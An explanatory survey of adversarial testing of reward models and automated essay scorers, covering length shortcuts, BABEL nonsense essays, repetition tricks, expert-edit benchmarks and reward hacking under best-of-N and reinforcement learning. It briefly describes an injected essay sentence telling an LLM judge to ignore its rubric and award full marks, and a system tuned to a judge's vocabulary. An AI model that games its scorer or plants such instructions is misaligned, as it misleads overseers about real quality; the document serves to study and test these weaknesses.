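# Adversarial testing of reward models for text quality

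## What is a reward model for text quality, and why test it with specially made texts?

A reward model for text quality is a machine-learning model that takes in a text and returns a score for how good it is. Developers train it on human judgments, usually comparisons between two texts written for the same task. They then use its scores in place of new human judgments to pick the best of several drafts or to train a language model. To find out what the scores depend on, an adversarial tester writes, edits or searches for texts that are clearly better or worse than some other text, and checks whether the scores agree. Such tests are needed because good writing tends to have incidental features, such as greater length or neat formatting, and a model can do well on ordinary data by tracking those features instead of quality.

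### From comparisons to a score

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) describes a reward model for short summaries of Reddit posts. The team showed hired labelers two summaries of the same post and asked which was better. Each answer produced a preference pair, which is two texts for the same task with a label marking the one people judged better. The team published 64,832 of these pairs. To make the reward model, they took a language model that could already write summaries, added a small final layer that outputs a single number, and trained the whole model on the pairs.

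The usual bridge from comparisons to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives it in this form:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

Suppose text A scores 3 and text B scores 2. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 / 1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. In training, the penalty on each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text people chose. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if people chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty.

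The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change no prediction, and a score of 4.2 means nothing by itself. The added constant can even vary from one task to the next, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*, so training does not determine how scores on different tasks compare. The tests therefore compare texts written for the same task.

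Developers usually report a reward model's pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the text people preferred. They compute this share on pairs they kept out of training.

### Two uses of the score, and why both find its errors

The simpler use is best-of-N selection. A writer model (the language model whose texts the reward model scores, called the policy in technical papers) produces N texts for the same task, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The writer model does not change.

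In reinforcement learning, the writer model produces a text, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the writer model so that high-scoring texts become more probable. This cycle repeats many times, a million in the main runs of Stiennon and colleagues. They also subtracted a penalty from the reward when the writer model drifted far from its starting point, partly to keep it from producing texts unlike those in the reward model's training data. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between them. Two reward models that rank every pair identically, and so have the same pairwise accuracy, can therefore produce different writer models.

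Both uses favour texts that the scorer overrates. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare best-of-N to the "winner's curse" in auctions. The highest bid usually comes from someone who overestimated the item, and the highest score among many texts is likewise more likely to be an overestimate. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a generator can produce three texts. Two are common, with probability 0.49 each and true quality 0.9 and 0.6. The third is rare, with probability 0.02, and has the lowest true quality, 0.4, but it is full of a feature that the reward model wrongly scores highly. The reward model gives the three texts scores of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, respectively.

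On ordinary data this scorer looks excellent. Draw two different texts at random from the generator and it ranks them correctly about 92% of the time, because the rare text seldom turns up. Best-of-N gives the rare text more chances to turn up, and whenever it does, it wins:

| N | Chance that the worst text is the one kept | Average true quality of the text kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
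| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.76 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 256 | 99% | 0.40 |

A little selection helps, since it mostly picks the better of the two common texts, but heavy selection gives worse results than none. Reinforcement learning leads to the same result by making the rare text common. Raising the score without improving what the score was meant to measure is called reward hacking. It can happen without anyone knowing the scorer's weakness, since keeping whatever scores well is enough, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*.

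Not every error does harm. A scorer that overrates all texts by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, and Khalaf and colleagues show that, depending on how the errors relate to quality, stronger selection can also improve texts all the way. What matters is whether the errors sit among the highest scores, where a pairwise accuracy figure from ordinary texts gives little information. (Stiennon and colleagues did measure a decline in quality when they optimised hard against an early version of their reward model.)

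### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that goes with quality in the training data without being quality. Length is the standard example. Take five invented preference pairs, and a scorer that awards one point for every 50 words and ignores everything else:

| Task | Words in preferred text | Words in rejected text | Scores | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of complaint | 180 | 110 | 3.6 and 2.2 | Yes |
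| Book review | 240 | 160 | 4.8 and 3.2 | Yes |
| Recipe | 150 | 90 | 3.0 and 1.8 | Yes |
| Travel directions | 130 | 100 | 2.6 and 2.0 | Yes |
| News summary | 70 | 95 | 1.4 and 1.9 | No |

In the first four pairs, the longer text won because it contained something useful that the shorter one left out. In the fifth, the longer text lost because it rambled. The word-counter therefore gets 80% of the pairs right, which would look like a strong result, since Stiennon and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other on only 72% of comparisons. More data of the same kind wouldn't reveal that it only counts words, because it would also get 80% right on a thousand more pairs with the same mix.

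One specially made text does reveal that the model only counts words. An editer cuts the 180-word letter to 120 words by removing a paragraph that repeats the request, and readers agree that the shorter letter is better. The word-counter scores the original 3.6 and the shorter letter 2.4. By the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores imply that 77% of readers will prefer the original.

Real data sets favour longer texts less strongly than this invented one, but reward models trained on them still learn to favour length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three sets of preference pairs. Always choosing the longer text was right 55.7% of the time for answers to open questions with human labels, 59.6% for technical answers ranked by upvotes, and 63.1% for dialogues with machine-made labels. These imbalances are mild, yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation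 between a trained reward model's score and length was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 on the three sets. In most pairs, the reward models gave the two texts similar scores. When the gap was large, the longer text usually scored higher, including in most of the cases where the higher score went to the wrong text.

Singhal and colleagues then trained writer models without a reward model, using only a formula that rewarded texts for being close to a chosen length. On the open questions, these writers beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for writers trained on a reward model's score. On the dialogues, the figures were 64% and 63%. Language models judged these comparisons in place of human readers, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these judges may also be biased toward longer texts.

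Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length, and some have overshot. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five trained reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer of similar length, and a wordy version of the correct answer (477 words). A model that judged only correctness would score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not it was wordy. None of the five did. An older model was no better than chance when the answers were of ordinary length, but often picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models erred the other way and scored short wrong answers above long correct ones. Length still affects scores, but the direction depends on the model, so a tester has to try both longer and shorter texts.

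*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) considers other possible shortcuts that a program can count: paragraph breaks, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks and the asterisks that produce bold type. It is hard to stop a reward model from relying on these features because they carry some real information about quality and tend to occur together. Many scoring rules fit the same preference pairs, so suppressing one shortcut may just make the model rely more on others that occur with it. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty during reinforcement learning, the writer model's answers got shorter, but they also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

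### What counts as a real improvement

The edited letter revealed the word-counter's flaw only because readers agreed that the edit had improved the letter. Testing therefore needs a definition of improvement that does not rely on the score. We can count a change as an improvement if suitable readers judge the changed version to be better without knowing which version was edited. Stiennon and colleagues followed this procedure when they asked labelers to improve existing summaries and had other labelers compare the two versions blind.

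The purpose of a text determines which readers are suitable. A summary should serve someone who has not read the original, so the team had labelers write down what they understood from each summary before they read the post.

But readers disagree, and not always because they are careless. Stiennon and colleagues give an example in which labelers compared two summaries of a text about a woman who dreads shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary covered more of her worries but got a detail wrong, while the other was accurate but missed the main point. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second. The researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time on one set of comparisons, and about 95% of the time when they had discussed the cases.

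Readers can also agree and still be wrong. In an earlier project on learning from human feedback, labelers gave high marks to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. A reward model trained on such labels would reproduce the mistake, and a test relying on the same labelers would not catch it. How well the definition works therefore depends on how good the readers are and how much time they have.

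### Trained reward models and LLM judges

Many developers now skip the special training and ask a general language model which of two texts is better, using a written prompt to give this "LLM judge" its criteria. One such prompt, from the early chat evaluation MT-Bench and reprinted in Lambert's textbook, instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and not to let the length or order of the answers influence its choice. Testing is needed to find out whether the judge follows these instructions.

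LLM judges do the same job as reward models, and developers can game them in the same way. Wahi describes a production system in which a program revised a writer model's instructions so that more of its explanations would pass an LLM judge. After the instructions adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, the share that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at finding actual defects. However, LLM judges and reward models get their preferences from different sources, so a fault in one doesn't prove a fault in the other. According to Lambert, LLM judges also tend to do worse than trained reward models on benchmarks designed for reward models.

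### Four sorts of test text

The most direct check is to improve a text and have blind readers confirm that it is better; the score should then rise. The most informative improvements are those that would lower the score if the model relied on a suspected shortcut, as with the shortened letter. That letter was a constrained test text, which is made from another text under a stated limit, such as changing only its length, word order or style. The limit helps the tester identify what caused a change in score.

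In a degradation test, the tester makes a text worse and checks that its score falls. Stiennon and colleagues did this by shuffling sentences and by swapping the roles of the people in a summary. The swapped summary still read smoothly but reported the wrong events. Its length, vocabulary and tone barely changed, so a scorer that relied only on those features would miss the damage.

Inflated texts contain added material that is worthless or irrelevant, such as repetition, ornament or a stock phrase. This is a manipulation test, and the score should not rise when this material is added. The same team repeated a post's title twice, and added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice.

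The remaining sort comes from automated search. A program makes small changes to a poor text, keeps those that raise the score and repeats, often arriving at wording that no human tester would have tried. An adversarial text is one that someone writes or searches for to get a score it does not deserve. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, observe that failure is unusually easy to define for scorers, because a scorer fails when it rates a text that people rejected above the one they chose. They also describe the writer model in reinforcement learning as an adversary of the reward model. Like the search program, the writer model keeps producing texts and moving towards whatever scores highest, and it makes far more attempts than most testers can.

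## What happened when people tried to fool essay-scoring software?

Software that grades student essays was the first text-quality scorer that people systematically tried to fool. Developers have built such programs since the 1960s, and they work much like reward models. A developer collects human-graded essays and trains the program to predict the grades. The early programs added up features such as word length, with weights chosen to match the human grades. Perelman recounts in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020) that Ellis Page, who founded the field, called the quality a grader cares about a "trin" and its measurable stand-in a "prox". A prox is a shortcut that the developer builds in on purpose. In Page's example, the share of words missing from a list of common words stands in for good word choice.

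### Experts try to trick e-rater

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE exam for applicants to graduate schools, organised an early attempt to fool its own essay scorer, e-rater. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited specialists in writing, linguistics, language testing and software to write essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. Human readers graded the same essays, and their grades served as the deserved scores.

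According to a summary by NCTE, the US association of English teachers, the readers agreed with one another to within one point 92% of the time, while e-rater came within one point of the readers only 65% of the time. The specialists wrote these essays to cause errors, so the 65% figure doesn't measure e-rater's accuracy on ordinary essays. They found it easier to get scores that were too high than too low. One of the most successful tricks was simply to repeat whole paragraphs. Some essays that did this got e-rater's top score of 6 but very low grades from the readers. Copying key phrases from the question also worked.

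ETS later added "advisories" to e-rater that flag essays that are, for example, too repetitive or off-topic. In high-stakes exams, a person usually reviews the flagged essays.

### Grammatical nonsense

Les Perelman, a former director of writing programs at MIT, wanted to show that a meaningless essay could get a high score. In 2014, he and three undergraduates built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator (BABEL). The user enters up to three keywords, and the program fills grammatical sentence patterns at random with long, rare words. One sentence it produced was "theater is the most fundamental amygdala of humanity."

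The team based BABEL's design largely on what ETS had published about e-rater. E-rater measured vocabulary by how long and how rare the words were, and development and organisation by the number and length of the paragraphs. None of these measurements requires a sentence to make sense. After four weeks of weekly meetings, BABEL's essays were getting high scores from all four scoring programs the team could access.

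Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to ETS's practice site for the GRE. They scored from 4 to 6 on a scale of 1 to 6, and 16 got a 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long. He had made the long essays by mixing paragraphs from two shorter ones, so length seems to have helped even when the added text was more nonsense. In the real GRE, a person also grades each essay, and ETS brings in a second person if the first disagrees with e-rater, so a BABEL essay would have been unlikely to keep its 6.

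ETS researchers repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays for 100 exam questions. Most got a 4 or 5 from the 2014 version of e-rater. The 2016 version gave somewhat lower scores on most of the exam tasks, but those scores were still much higher than the essays deserved.

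The vocabulary measurements of the BABEL essays did not overlap with those of student essays. E-rater could not use this difference to detect them because it only added up weighted features, and BABEL essays had plenty of the features that usually accompany good writing. Cahill and colleagues therefore trained a separate classifier on the same features to tell BABEL essays from student essays. It made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays. Out of 434,656 essays from real exams, it flagged fewer than 100, and human graders had given all but one of these the lowest grade or marked them as impossible to score.

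Perelman called the detector a solution in search of a problem. It recognises the output of one program, which no student could use in an exam room, and leaves the scoring rule unchanged. Cahill and colleagues accept that they dealt with only one way of gaming the system, and that an essay with some nonsense mixed into reasonable text would be harder to catch. They also tried a more general check that measures how closely the words of an essay are related in meaning. On four of the five exam tasks, the most coherent BABEL essays only matched the least coherent student essays. On the fifth, where students summarised and compared two sources, the two groups overlapped considerably.

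### Song lyrics, false facts and shuffled sentences

BABEL essays are an extreme case. Singla, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Calling Out Bluff*, tested mostly milder changes, modelled on what students do to bluff in exams. They started with 2,600 essays by high-school students and used fifteen kinds of alteration:

- They added material: Wikipedia sentences on or off the topic, repeated sentences, song lyrics, political speeches, parts of the reading passage, true facts or false ones.
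- They deleted the beginning, the end or random sentences.
- They introduced grammar mistakes, swapped in ill-fitting synonyms or shuffled the sentences.
- They replaced the whole essay with a BABEL essay.

The researchers changed at most a quarter of each essay, except in the BABEL test. They reported that people took about 3 to 4 points off an altered essay on a ten-point scale, while the automated scorers did anything from adding a point to taking off two.

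The five scorers behaved differently, however. EASE, an open-source program that relies on measured features, scored about 82% of altered essays above the originals, usually by a small amount. Memory-Nets, a neural network that compares each essay with stored examples for each grade, raised about half the scores and lowered the other half, often by a lot. The best of the five, a neural network called LSTM-MoT, raised the score of only about 9% of the essays with added or deleted material. Added sentences affected the scores in much the same way whether or not they were relevant to the question.

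The BABEL essays give another comparison. Each scorer graded them on eight exam questions with different scales, so the table converts the scores to a share of the available range:

| Scorer | Main method | Lowest and highest average score for BABEL essays |
|---|---|---|
| SkipFlow | Neural network designed to capture coherence | 20% to 40% |
| LSTM-MoT | Neural network | 30% to 57% |
| EASE | Measured features | 30% to 80% |
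| Memory-Nets | Neural network with stored examples | 60% to 100% |
| BERT scorer | Pretrained language model plus measured features | 87% to 97% |

Singla and colleagues write that almost all the scorers gave these essays at least 60% of the range, but by their own figures only the last two did so consistently. The BERT scorer's result is the most surprising, because it gave nonsense nearly full marks even though its developers had designed it to catch essays that had shuffled paragraphs or ignored the question.

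The team surveyed 200 people about eight of the alterations to check that they made the essays worse. Between 69% (for shuffled sentences) and 92% (for song lyrics) gave the altered essay a lower score. Some participants saw the original and its score first, so they knew which version had been altered and may have scored it more harshly. The survey still supports the main finding, since large majorities lowered their scores for changes that several of the scoring programs rewarded.

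A follow-up paper, *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021), concluded that recent neural scorers treat an essay as a "bag of words", a collection of words whose order hardly matters. This would explain why shuffling sentences had so little effect on scores.

### Scorers built on language models

The closest recent equivalent of a reward model is the scorer in Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*. These ETS researchers took DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, added a small network that outputs one number, and trained it on about 15,500 school essays with human grades from 1 to 6. Then they altered some 10,000 other essays and measured the average change in score:

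| Alteration | Average change |
|---|---|
| Scramble all the words | −2.10 |
| Scramble the order of blocks of text | −0.06 |
| Add ten words typical of high-scoring essays | −0.09 |
| Add a paragraph of impressive-sounding filler | −0.05 |
| Repeat the whole essay once | +0.93 |
| Repeat the whole essay twice | +1.28 |

Repetition still raised scores, as it had when the specialists used it against e-rater in 2001, but the fancy vocabulary that had worked well for BABEL no longer helped. A single repetition raised the score by at least a point for nearly 80% of essays. The scorer probably used length as a shortcut here too, and since few students repeat text within an essay, it had little chance to learn that repetition is worthless. Ravindran and Choi tested only one model and one filler paragraph. A simple program could catch exact copies, but the scorer gave essays higher scores for containing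 them.

An LLM judge may handle repetition better. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) tested a system that scores students' answers from 1 to 5. GPT-5-series models look for specific features in an answer, and a statistical formula turns these into a score. The answers averaged 54 words and explained how the student would handle a situation, such as a quarrel between two leaders of a group project. Repeating the answer lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82. Adding a restatement of the situation made answers 77% longer but left the average almost unchanged, at 3.12. Adding a stock sentence about acting in a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner" raised the average to 3.28. When Walsh and Ivan paired answers with questions about a different skill, the average fell to 1.69.

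These results are encouraging, but they do not show that LLM judges have solved the problem Ravindran and Choi found. The two studies differ in text length, the kind of scorer and the quality it was supposed to measure, so the LLM may not explain the different results. Both authors also work for the company that runs the test.

LLM judges are also vulnerable to instructions that students write in their essays. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) describes a test that adds a sentence to the end of each essay telling the judge to ignore its grading instructions and award the maximum score. Such attacks do not always work. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), an LLM judge of short answers rejected more than 90% of worthless or manipulative submissions, including orders to mark the answer correct. Its mistakes included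 giving partial credit to answers that contained only self-praise. It also sometimes accepted the single word "solution" after filling in the missing reasoning from the reference material.

### Construct-irrelevant variance

These experiments test for what educational testers call construct-irrelevant variance. This is variation in scores that comes from something other than the ability the test should measure (the "construct"), such as a habit of padding.

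When an essay's text was tripled, Ravindran and Choi's scorer raised its score by an average of 1.49 points if its human grade was 3, but by only 0.01 if its human grade was 6. If two students both wrote essays that deserved a 3 and only one tripled the text, their scores would differ by about 1.5 points for a reason unrelated to the writing skill being measured. If every student did it, the gap between adequate and excellent essays would shrink by about 1.5 points.

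An essay scorer can agree closely with human graders and still be fooled. Researchers in this field usually measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. Ravindran and Choi's scorer reached 0.87 on unaltered essays but still rewarded repetition. Reward models can likewise have high pairwise accuracy and still be fooled.

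Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on what the test measures. Spelling matters in a writing exam but not in Walsh and Ivan's test, which measures skills such as collaboration. Walsh and Ivan replaced, deleted or inserted characters at random and found little effect on scores until the error rate passed 30%, when the text was barely legible. This tolerance of errors suits their test but would be a serious flaw in scoring a writing exam. By the same standard, the lower scores for repeated answers are not clearly a success. Walsh and Ivan argue that repetition makes an answer less clear, but they also count structure and organisation as irrelevant to their test, and a student who repeats a good answer has shown no less skill at collaboration.

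### Do real students write such essays?

Defenders of essay scorers reply that these experiments have little bearing on real exams because students don't write like this. They are right about BABEL, since Cahill and colleagues found hardly anything like its output in hundreds of thousands of exam essays, and Perelman never expected students to use it. ETS has also argued that a human reader guards against such tricks, and that students who use e-rater for practice have little to gain by fooling it.

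FairTest's *Testing Computerized Writing Exams (expanded)* reports that a pupil in Virginia got the top score from an ETS system after filling his opening paragraph with the sentence "I just wanted to see if this computer program worked". He needed no text generator or special knowledge to do this. However, FairTest campaigns against standardised testing, and one pupil doesn't show how common the trick is.

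Coaching is a more serious concern. Perelman cites a 2012 study by ETS researchers in which e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human graders did. The researchers suggested that coaching schools might be teaching students to memorise long passages, which human graders would mark down as slightly off-topic but e-rater would credit for good grammar and structure. Milder attempts to game the software seem to achieve little. In an ETS experiment that Cahill and colleagues describe, replacing up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms left 80% to 90% of e-rater's scores unchanged. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay.

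The reply also leaves out students who aren't trying to game anything. E-rater gave African American test takers lower scores than human graders did. Perelman attributes this to the software detecting non-standard verb forms well but other errors, such as wrong articles and prepositions, poorly. If he is right, some honest writers get lower scores because the software relies on what it can easily measure.

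A student sits an exam once and doesn't see the score while writing. A writer model trained on a reward model's scores can end up producing text that no student would hand in, so what students would naturally write doesn't matter when testing a reward model.

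## Does the model prefer a text that a person has improved?

Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on summaries that labelers had improved by hand. The editors had made only minimal changes, and other labelers had done a blind comparison of each edited summary with its original.

These labelers preferred the edited version 85.6% of the time. The larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, gave it the higher score 83.7% of the time. (The paper's main text gives slightly lower figures, 84.1% and 82.8%.) A good reward model should come close to the labelers' figure, not to 100%, because the labelers did not prefer the edited version in about one case in seven.

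### How the mix of edits can hide a length bias

The reward model judged edits that made the summary longer about as well as people did, but it did much worse on edits that made the summary shorter. It gave the higher score to 89.2% of the longer edits, while the labelers preferred 88.6% of them. For the shorter edits, the figures were 66.0% and 76.2%. Most of the edits made the summary longer, so the reward model's overall figure was close to the labelers'.

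The averages imply how many edits were shorter. If s is that share, then 89.2 × (1 − s) + 66.0 × s = 83.7, which gives s = 0.24, or about a quarter. The same figures show what the team would have found with a different mix:

| Share of edits that shorten the summary | Reward model scores the edit higher | Labelers prefer the edit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 88.6% | −0.6 points |
| About a quarter (the actual mix) | 83.7% | 85.6% | 1.9 points |
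| Half | 77.6% | 82.4% | 4.8 points |
| All | 66.0% | 76.2% | 10.2 points |

Only the mix of edits changed between these rows, not the reward model. An average from an edit test therefore means little unless the tester also reports results for longer and shorter edits separately.

Some of the difference comes from the labelers, who also liked longer edits more. Their approval fell by 12.4 points from longer to shorter edits, while the reward model's fell by 23.2, so the model seems to have learned a real preference of the labelers and roughly doubled it. Using a larger model did not reduce this drop. It was also 23.2 points for the smaller reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, which scored about 2.4 points lower on both kinds of edit.

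The reward model preferred 89.2% of the longer edits, but there is no sign that it could distinguish the ones people liked from the ones they rejected. It agreed with the labelers on 80.2% of these pairs. If it had picked 89.2% of the longer edits at random, it would have agreed with them 80.3% of the time, because the labelers also preferred most of the edits (0.892 × 0.886 + 0.108 × 0.114 = 0.803). On shorter edits, the agreement was 65.5%, against 58.4% expected by chance, so the model had some ability to distinguish those. These comparisons are approximate because the agreement figures leave out cases where the labeler was uncertain.

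The reward model responded to some very small changes in meaning. In one summary, an editor corrected "loved" to "liked" in a sentence about what a girl had told the writer, and the score rose by 0.82. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that increase corresponds to a predicted 69% of readers preferring the correction. In another summary, about a friend who smashed the writer's phone, an editor changed "friend" to "phone" in a phrase about losing a good friend. The score fell by 0.64, which corresponds to a predicted 35% preferring the edited version.

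### Edits by professional writers

Summaries are a narrow test of writing, since the labelers mainly judged how faithfully a summary conveyed the post. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) studied literary style instead in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* They hired 18 people with formal training in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction written by three language models. The editors made 8,035 edits, which were collected as LAMP (Language model Authored, Manually Polished).

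The writers labeled each edit with the fault it corrected. The most common faults were awkward wording (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), unnecessary explanation (18%) and cliché (17%). In one paragraph about the pandemic, for example, a writer removed a comparison of the days to "endless corridors" and wrote instead that the days "blurred into themselves". The writers also scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing it.

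Those scores were not blind, so the team ran a separate check. Twelve of the writers ranked three versions of paragraphs they had not seen before: the original, one edited by another writer and one edited by a language model. They put the human-edited version first 65% of the time. Its average rank was about 1.5, against 2.0 for the machine-edited version and 2.5 for the original. The human edits therefore improved the text on the whole, though not in every case.

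In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), the same researchers used an enlarged LAMP collection to train reward models for writing quality. They had 1,282 pairs of original and edited paragraphs and used 1,000 for training. Some models learned to pick the edited paragraph from a pair, some to predict the writer's score for a single paragraph, and some to do both. The best of the ten models learned both tasks and was built on ModernBERT-Large, which is far smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model used for seven of the others.

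The professional edits of AI text in LAMP differ from the edits in the summary test. Only 8% were insertions that added substantial text, while 18% were deletions. A reward model trained on these edits could learn to favour short texts, the reverse of the bias that Stiennon and colleagues found. Checking for this would again require separate results for edits that lengthen the text and edits that shorten it.

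### A benchmark for writing quality

To test these models, Chakrabarty and colleagues combined five sets of preference pairs into a benchmark of 4,729 comparisons. They also tested a general reward model called Skywork, which had scored 93% on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, and several LLM judges. For comparison, they included Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent:

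| Set of pairs | How the better text was chosen | Best writing reward model | AI detector | General reward model | GPT-4o as LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror: award-winning authors against AI imitations | Assumed to be the author's | 99.8 | 100.0 | 90.3 | 7.5 |
| Art or Artifice: New Yorker stories and AI stories | Experts' rankings | 80.6 | 72.6 | 68.1 | 56.2 |
| LAMP test set: AI paragraphs, edited and unedited | Writers' rankings | 72.6 | 56.5 | 54.2 | 37.8 |
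| Style Mimic: award-winning authors against student imitations | Assumed to be the author's | 67.3 | 47.3 | 34.0 | 47.7 |
| LM Arena: two chatbot answers | Users' votes | 51.0 | 48.4 | 55.8 | 55.4 |
| Average of the five sets | | 74.3 | 65.0 | 60.5 | 40.9 |

The best writing reward model beat the general one by almost 14 points on average. It was trained on only 1,000 pairs of paragraphs, which suggests that careful expert edits are very informative. The general model's 60.5% shows that a high score on a general benchmark doesn't guarantee good judgment of prose.

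However, the average gives all five sets equal weight, though they differ greatly in size. Four of the sets contain every pair twice, once in each order, so the benchmark has only 3,344 distinct pairs. Of these, 1,959 come from LM Arena. If every distinct pair counted equally, the writing reward model would score about 64% and the general one about 61%.

The writing reward model did no better than chance on LM Arena. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that public votes are noisier than expert judgments. Ordinary users may also have different preferences from professional writers. If so, a model trained on professional edits would be the wrong scorer for a general chatbot.

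### Good writing or just less AI phrasing?

The AI detector Pangram scored 65.0%, higher than the general reward model and all the LLM judges, even though it is designed to recognise AI text rather than judge quality. The benchmark may therefore partly measure how well a model recognises AI text.

A perfect AI detector that couldn't judge quality would score 100% on Synthetic Mirror, where the human text always counts as better. Art or Artifice has four stories for each task, one of them human, so half of the possible pairs include the human story. If experts always preferred that story, the detector would get those pairs right and half of the rest by chance, for a score of 75%. It would score 50% by chance on the other three sets, for an average of 65% across all five. Pangram's results on the individual sets are also close to these figures.

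Without Synthetic Mirror, the averages fall to 67.9% for the best writing reward model, 56.2% for the detector, Pangram, and 53.0% for the general reward model. The writing reward model keeps its lead, so it must have learned something that Pangram did not, though that could still be a more refined form of AI detection.

The training data make this a plausible shortcut. The writers edited only AI text, and many of their edits removed phrases that AI uses too often. The word "unspoken", for example, appeared in about 15% of the AI paragraphs in LAMP. A scorer could therefore learn to lower a text's score for each such phrase. This would help it rank AI paragraphs, since readers prefer the edited versions. It would be of little use for comparing two human texts, since neither has many of these phrases.

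The LAMP test set can't rule out this shortcut, because a program that only counts phrases would do well on it. The poor result of Pangram, an AI-text detector, doesn't rule it out either, because a detector may give every AI paragraph nearly the same score, edited or not, and the researchers broke ties at random.

Style Mimic is more informative because people wrote all of its texts. The best writing reward model scored 67.3%, so it apparently learned to recognize more than AI phrasing. But other models trained on the same edits did not. Four of the Llama models scored more than 99% on Synthetic Mirror and between 71% and 75% on the LAMP test set, but only 39% to 54% on Style Mimic. A model that only counted AI phrases would produce the same pattern. Even the best model's result is somewhat uncertain, because the labels are based on the assumption that every award-winning author wrote better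 than the student who imitated them.

A later version of the best model made the problem worse. To help it recognise good human writing, the team added to its training data 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, all scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by creative-writing students, all scored 7.5. The retrained model then gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, while the medians for language models ranged from 4.8 to 6.6 when the writing prompts gave little detail. Chakrabarty and colleagues take this as evidence that the model generalises, since its training data did not include most of the authors it scored. But all the purely human paragraphs in the added data had high scores, so the model could also have learned that human writing deserves a high score.

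To separate quality from origin, a tester needs pairs in which a language model wrote the better text and a person wrote the worse one. Readers who don't know the origin of either text should confirm which is better. A reward model that just penalizes AI text would get these pairs wrong.

LLM judges can have the opposite bias. GPT-4o chose the AI imitation over the award-winning author's paragraph in more than 92% of the Synthetic Mirror comparisons. Five worked examples in its prompt raised its accuracy on this set from 7.5% to 39.5%, and the reasoning model o3 reached 67.7%. *StoryAlign* (2026) reports that a widely used automatic method of evaluating stories was right on 94% of pairs of AI stories but on only 54% of pairs with one human and one AI story. Testers should therefore report separate results for pairs of AI texts, pairs of human texts and mixed pairs.

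### Adding the edits one at a time

A reward model can recognise a fully edited paragraph without responding to the individual improvements in it. To test for this, Chakrabarty and colleagues took paragraphs from the LAMP test set, restored the original wording and applied the writer's edits one by one. The median score of their best model rose by 0.2 with each edit. With about eight edits per paragraph, this adds up to roughly 1.6 points on the ten-point scale. The model was trained only on paragraphs with none or all of their edits.

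This is good evidence that the score responds to small changes and doesn't just jump when a text looks professionally edited. It is weaker evidence that the score follows quality, since a score that only penalized AI phrases would also rise step by step as they were removed. The median gain could also be positive even if many edits lowered the score.

A stricter version would collect a blind verdict on every step. The tester could then check whether the score rises for edits that readers like and stays flat or falls for those they reject. The summary test had such verdicts because each edited summary went to a second labeler. For LAMP, the blind readers ranked only complete paragraphs. (In a separate study, nine writers ranked edited drafts that the reward model had selected.)

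### Pairs matched for correctness and length

Another way to rule out AI detection is to compare only AI texts. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Correctness* with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese preference pairs. They also tried to remove differences in correctness and length, so that a scorer would have to judge creativity, style and emotional effect.

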